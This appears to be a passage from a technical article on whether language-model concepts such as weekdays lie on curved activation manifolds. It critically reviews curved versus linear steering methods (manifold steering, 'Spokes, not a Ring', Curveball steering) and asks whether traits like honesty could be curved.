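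The shared distances can be used to transfer a probe from one model to another. Picozzi described each prompt by its distances to a fixed set of other prompts and trained a probe on these distances to sort prompts into eight topics. On new prompts, the probe was 72% accurate in the model it was trained on and 66% accurate in other models, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The probe uses only predictions, so steering a second model towards one of the topics would still require calculating a step from that model's own activations.

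## What happens when activations lie on a curve and steering follows a straight line?

The days of the week repeat, so storing them in order along one direction would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, whereas a circle keeps them adjacent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024), which reported the weekday circle, also reported circles for the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues found these circles by grouping sparse-autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. By writing points on a circle into the activations, they also gathered evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate which day falls a given number of days after another.

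Two unrelated features can also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues use a definition that excludes such pairs. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that the two coordinates are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or so that one coordinate is zero in a large share of cases. The weekday circle is not reducible, because one coordinate tells us about the other (a point at the far right must be halfway up) and no straight line passes through more than two of the seven days. Engels and colleagues accept that the feature is still linear in the sense that the circle lies in a plane.

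### Why one vector doesn't fit every day

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 51.4° further round, Tuesday and Friday are 1.95 apart in a straight line and 2.69 apart along the arc. The midpoint of the straight line is 0.22 from the centre. Its distances to the seven days range from 0.81 to 1.22, so it isn't close to any of them.

Over short distances, the line and the arc are nearly the same length: neighbouring days are 0.87 apart in a straight line and 0.90 along the arc. But a step that takes us from one day to the next doesn't work elsewhere on the circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points almost the opposite way. If we add the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday, we end up well outside the circle and about a third of the way back around towards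 Wednesday.

A difference in means for "one day later" built from all seven days would be the zero vector, because the seven steps from each day to the next lead back to the starting point and so add up to zero. This is true of any closed loop. A rotation of 51.4° in the plane does move every day on by one, and it is an ordinary Euclidean operation, but it doesn't add the same vector to every point.

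A step along a curve therefore has to depend on the starting point. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, gives a general formula:

h′ = h + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Here γ is the curve, z is the activation's current position along it, and α is how far to move. On the weekday circle, z is an angle, and α = 51.4° gives the two different steps above. If γ is a straight line, z cancels and the formula becomes additive steering with a fixed vector.

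### Steering along a fitted curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, tests this idea on Llama 3.1 8B. The model answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. The researchers average the layer 28 activations over all questions that share an answer. They keep the 64 directions in which activations vary most and draw a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through the averages. This curve, called the activation manifold, is closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

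They build a second curve from the model's predictions. For weekdays, each prediction is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They average these lists for each answer, take square roots and fit another spline, which they call the behaviour manifold.

If the two curves match, answers that are far apart along one should be far apart along the other. Wurgaft and colleagues measure distance along the activation curve by cutting it into short pieces and adding up their Euclidean lengths. They do the same for the behaviour curve, using Hellinger distance. The table gives the correlation between distances along the behaviour curve and two kinds of distance between activations.

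| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On a perfect circle, straight-line distance and distance along the arc increase together, so their correlation is about 0.98. The correlations for weekdays and months are lower than a circle would produce, which suggests that the real curves bend through more dimensions than a circle does.

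The figures for letters and ages are less impressive than they look. Suppose the averages for 91 ages had no structure, and were all equally far from one another in both activations and predictions. If we joined them in order of age, the distance along either curve would be roughly proportional to the difference in age, so the correlation between the two would be close to 1. The straight-line distances would all be equal and would predict nothing. Sampling noise makes the distances between real averages more equal, and there were only about ten questions for each age and two for each letter. Wurgaft and colleagues also supplied the order for these two tasks themselves. A useful control would be to join the averages in the same shuffled order for both curves and measure how far the correlation fell.

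The steering experiments are better evidence. For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one answer's average to the other's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the model's predictions. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability tended to jump between answers that weren't neighbours. Near the middle of these lines, the combined probability of all unrelated tokens sometimes exceeded that of any single answer.

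To put a number on this, they measured how far each prediction was from the nearest point on the behaviour curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

d = −ln(sum of √(P(y)Q(y)) over all answers y)

The distance between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) is 0.11. The distances along each path were added up, and a path with a lower total was called more natural.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line between the two averages. They then measured how closely the resulting activations followed the activation curve, using an R² score, where 1 means they lie exactly on it.

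| Task | Departure from natural predictions: curve | Departure: straight line | R² of the path found from behaviour | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight paths departed from natural predictions 2.8 times as much as the curved ones. In the reverse experiment, the search bent the path towards the activation curve in every task, although its target didn't include that curve. The match was far from exact, especially for ages. For every task except weekdays, the search also needed a penalty on unusual activation lengths to keep it away from a "high-norm shortcut". So activations off the curve can produce much the same predictions.

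Wurgaft and colleagues obtained similar results in two dimensions. They assigned ordinary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model long random walks on the grid. The model learned from these walks which words were neighbours, and its average activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the prediction up or down the grid without moving it sideways, while steering along a straight line again made the prediction jump.

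### What the straight line gets wrong

In these experiments the curve and the straight line have the same endpoints. A straight step from Tuesday already ends at Friday's average activation, so changing Tuesday into Friday doesn't require following the curve. The curve matters when the goal is to stop partway, for example to make a model answer 50 by moving halfway from 20 to 80.

The weekday totals also cover 50 points, so the average departure from the model's usual predictions is about 0.007 per point along the curve and 0.019 along the line. Both averages include the jumps and are still small compared with the 0.11 in the two-answer example.

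Some of the damage halfway along the line may come from softmax rather than the shape of the activations. In the earlier example with "father", "mother" and "friend", the straight line between two final activations raised "friend" from 0.39 at both ends to 0.72 in the middle, even though there was no curve of natural activations for the line to leave. Layer 28 is only four layers from the output, so the same effect could explain why unrelated tokens gain probability there.

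The comparison was also unequal because straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve changed only its components along the 64 chosen directions. Replacing the whole activation seemed to help when Oozeer and colleagues used the same behaviour curve and measure of naturalness. If it also helped here, it would have favoured the straight line, so it probably doesn't explain the curve's advantage. Changing the same components in both methods would settle the question.

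### A curved set of activations doesn't imply a different metric

Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the failures of linear steering to a mismatch between the flat geometry it assumes and the true, curved one. This explanation combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the activations for a family of concepts lie on a curve, and the second is that Euclidean distance is the wrong way to measure even a very short step.

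The weekday circle is curved, but it lies in an ordinary plane, where Euclidean distance still works. Wurgaft and colleagues measured distance along their curve by adding up the lengths of short straight pieces. Equal lengths along the curve went with roughly equal changes in the predictions, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays. Taken at face value, that correlation supports using Euclidean distance locally.

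Changing the metric changes the distances between activations but doesn't move the activations. Under the dot product, the steps from Tuesday to Wednesday and from Thursday to Friday both have length 0.87. Under the inner product that counts the second entry three times, their lengths are 0.91 and 1.50. We could test which inner product is better by taking short steps in different directions from the same activation and comparing their effects on the output, as the pullback metric does. Fitting a curve through average activations doesn't test this.

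Wurgaft and colleagues describe steering along the curve with a non-Euclidean metric. It multiplies every Euclidean length by a factor that is small where natural activations are common and large where they are rare, so the shortest path under this metric stays among natural activations even if its Euclidean length is greater. But at any one point the metric scales all directions equally, so angles remain Euclidean. The experiments followed the fitted spline and didn't calculate the shortest paths under this metric.

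The two claims need different fixes. If activations lie on a curve, the steering step must change with position, but we can still measure it with the dot product. If the local metric is wrong, the best step for a given probe changes even when the step is tiny and the activations lie on a straight line.

Straight-line distance can be badly misleading over longer ranges when a curve folds back on itself. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small video model to predict the movements of a car in a valley. Images of the car at the far wall and near the goal had similar activations, although the positions were far apart. Distance along the behaviour curve had a correlation of 0.06 with straight-line distance between activations and 0.99 with distance along the activation curve, which is also measured with the Euclidean metric.

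### Is there anything between two days?

A spline through seven averages includes points between them that no question produced. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether these points are meaningful in the model. They fitted the same kind of curve for Llama-3.1-8B, but steered at layer 2 on sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." To reach a point on the curve, they added the difference between that point and the average for the day in the sentence. If the target is another day's average, this is exactly the difference in means between the two days, so steering along the whole curve from one day to another is ordinary additive steering.

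When they moved round the curve in equal steps, the predictions hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. At layer 28, the layer Wurgaft and colleagues used, the change was smoother. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how close that layer is to the output, where changes in an activation affect token scores fairly directly. Layer 2 is followed by many more layers, which can shrink some differences and enlarge others.

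They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected the activation at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and higher between them. The low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from each day like spokes, resembling the basins other researchers have found around natural activations. Steps of equal Euclidean length had different effects depending on whether they started near a day or between two days, so Euclidean length was a poor local measure of effect at layer 2.

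If the gaps between days have a meaning, they might plausibly represent times of day. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift but found it small. Clock times turned the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned it about as much as clock times did. They then steered prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steps of the same length along a direction outside the weekday plane, computed from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

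The model doesn't seem to represent "Monday or Tuesday" as a point halfway between the two days. As the balance between the days shifted in sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre, by 21–27% when the days were equally likely. It stayed near the line from the centre to one day and didn't move round the curve.

A curve fitted to quiz questions may also be in the wrong place for other text. In nearly 33,000 web excerpts ending in a day of the week, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 times the circle's radius from their average. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced this distance to 0.23. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together and left their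 arrangement largely intact. Adding the difference between two points on the curve to an activation allows for this shift, but replacing the activation with a point on the curve doesn't.

These results weaken the case for a continuous weekday curve, but they don't rule out continuous curves for other concepts. The days have seven separate names, and the scores for those names account for much, but not all, of the sevenfold pattern in sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues leave colours and other continuous concepts for later work. They also accept that the high sensitivity between days might depend on where the spline runs, and that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations.

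### Curveball steering

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to measure and use curvature for attributes such as power-seeking and rudeness, which, unlike weekdays, have no natural order. They generated several thousand contrasting examples for each of eight attributes and worked with two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

To measure curvature, Raval and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress activations into short codes and then reconstruct them. For 500 random pairs of activations per attribute, they found the shortest path between the two codes, measuring its length by how far the reconstructed activation moves as the code follows the path. They then divided this length by the straight-line distance between the codes. The ratios were often well above 1, which they took as evidence against a Euclidean geometry.

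The ratio can be large without any curvature, because it divides a length between activations by a distance between codes, and the two are in different units. Suppose all the activations lie in a flat plane and the autoencoder makes everything ten times smaller. Two codes 1 apart then correspond to activations 10 apart, so the ratio is 10. If the autoencoder instead shrinks one axis twofold and the other tenfold, the ratios range from 2 to 10, so a wide spread isn't evidence of curvature either. A better test would divide the path's length by the straight-line distance between the two reconstructed activations. On the weekday circle, that ratio is 1.38 for Tuesday and Friday and 1.03 for neighbouring days.

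The short steps along these paths are also measured with Euclidean distance, so even the corrected ratio would show only whether the activations curve, not whether Euclidean distance is wrong between nearby activations.

The steering method uses kernel principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance after adding new coordinates, such as squares and products of the original entries. It never calculates these coordinates individually, because a formula gives the dot product between two expanded activations:

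k(x, y) = (x·y + c)ᵖ

Here c is a constant, and the power p is usually 2 or 3. With p = 1, the method is linear. Raval and colleagues keep 20 components as coordinates and compute the difference in means between the two groups in them. For each new token, they convert the activation to these coordinates, take a step of fixed length along the difference and convert back. They then add back the part of the activation that was lost in the conversion. The step is straight in the new coordinates but generally curved in activation space, where its size and direction depend on the starting activation.

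Converting back to an activation is the difficult part. With p = 2, the squares of the two entries add up to 1 at both Tuesday and Friday, so at the midpoint the averaged squares also add up to 1, as they would on the circle. But the entries themselves average to a point only 0.22 from the centre. No activation has both properties, so the method has to approximate, and its path depends on how it does so.

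Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball steering on artificial activations placed on spheres of different sizes. On the most strongly curved spheres, it stayed about three times closer to the surface than a straight step did. However, they increased curvature by shrinking the sphere while testing the same range of steps. On the smallest sphere, the longest straight step was 40 times the radius, so it was bound to leave the surface. In this test, Curveball steering converted its result back into an activation by taking a weighted average of stored activations, which keeps the result among them however large the step.

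The table gives the results on the language models. For the first four attributes, it shows the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the target answer to multiple-choice questions. For the other four, it shows the rise in a score out of 100 that another language model gave to free-form answers.

| Attribute | Llama, Curveball | Llama, straight | Phi, Curveball | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
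| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

Curveball steering did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. On free-form answers it did better in three, worse in four and the same in one, and it did much worse on humour and rudeness in Llama. The table has no measure of side effects, so we can't tell whether the larger shifts reduce fluency or general ability more.

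Even where the method performed better, curvature may not be the reason. Raval and colleagues divided the activations for resisting correction into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed considerably from the overall one. We would expect that if the activations lay on a curved surface, but also if the dataset mixed several behaviours. The researchers didn't test whether steering in several straight steps with the separate vectors would work as well.

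Raval and colleagues suggest a way to predict when Curveball will help. They correlated the length of each Curveball step with the distance between an example and its opposite. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for power-seeking, self-awareness and wealth-seeking, where Curveball did better than straight steps in Llama. It was −0.42 for accepting correction and close to zero for the four free-form traits, and Curveball did worse than straight steps on four of these five. The pattern is promising, but eight attributes are too few to establish it, and it still needs testing on attributes and models not used to find it.

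### Does honesty lie on a curve?

No experiment described here shows a curve for honesty. Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks whose answers have a known order and appear as the next token, so they could read the concept's arrangement directly from the model's predictions. Honesty is a property of a whole response and can't be read from any single token. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested for this reason, and say that such traits may need several geometric structures or a different kind of description.

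The usual data for a trait consists of two points, such as one average for honest answers and one for dishonest answers, which can't show whether the path between them curves. Detecting a curve requires at least one point in between, such as an average for evasive or partly true answers. But those answers may differ from fully honest ones in kind as well as in degree. An evasive answer leaves things out, while a lie asserts something false, so a bend in the path might reflect a second concept.

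Curveball steering avoids the shortage of averages by fitting the spread of individual activations. But activations also vary with topic, length and wording, and the 20 components that best describe this variation may have little to do with the trait. Raval and colleagues chose the kernel's settings to minimise the error in reconstructing activations, which favours settings that capture all of this variation. *Kernelized Activation Steering*, a later method, is also motivated by the objection that difference-in-means steering assumes concepts are linear when many features seem to lie on curves. Days of the week are good evidence for such curves, but they don't show whether a trait has one.

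The choices made in fitting a curve matter more when a concept has no known order. Anyone can check whether a curve fitted to weekdays passes through the days in the right sequence. With honesty, researchers have to decide which texts count as intermediate, which layer and how many directions to use, and how closely the curve should follow the averages, without a known order to check the result against. A spline that passes exactly through every average also follows the sampling noise, so with enough intermediate points it will look curved even if the true averages lie on a straight line.

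A convincing test would use responses that people had rated for honesty on a scale of, say, five levels. Researchers would average the activations at each level on half of the data and check whether the middle averages were farther from the straight line than random sampling would explain. They would then steer new prompts to the middle of the curve and to the middle of the line, changing the same components each time, and have people rate the responses. If both sets of responses were equally honest and coherent, the curve would have no practical use, even if it were real. This outcome seems quite possible, because Herbster and colleagues found that a single straight direction for honesty worked in settings very different from the 50 scenarios used to find it.
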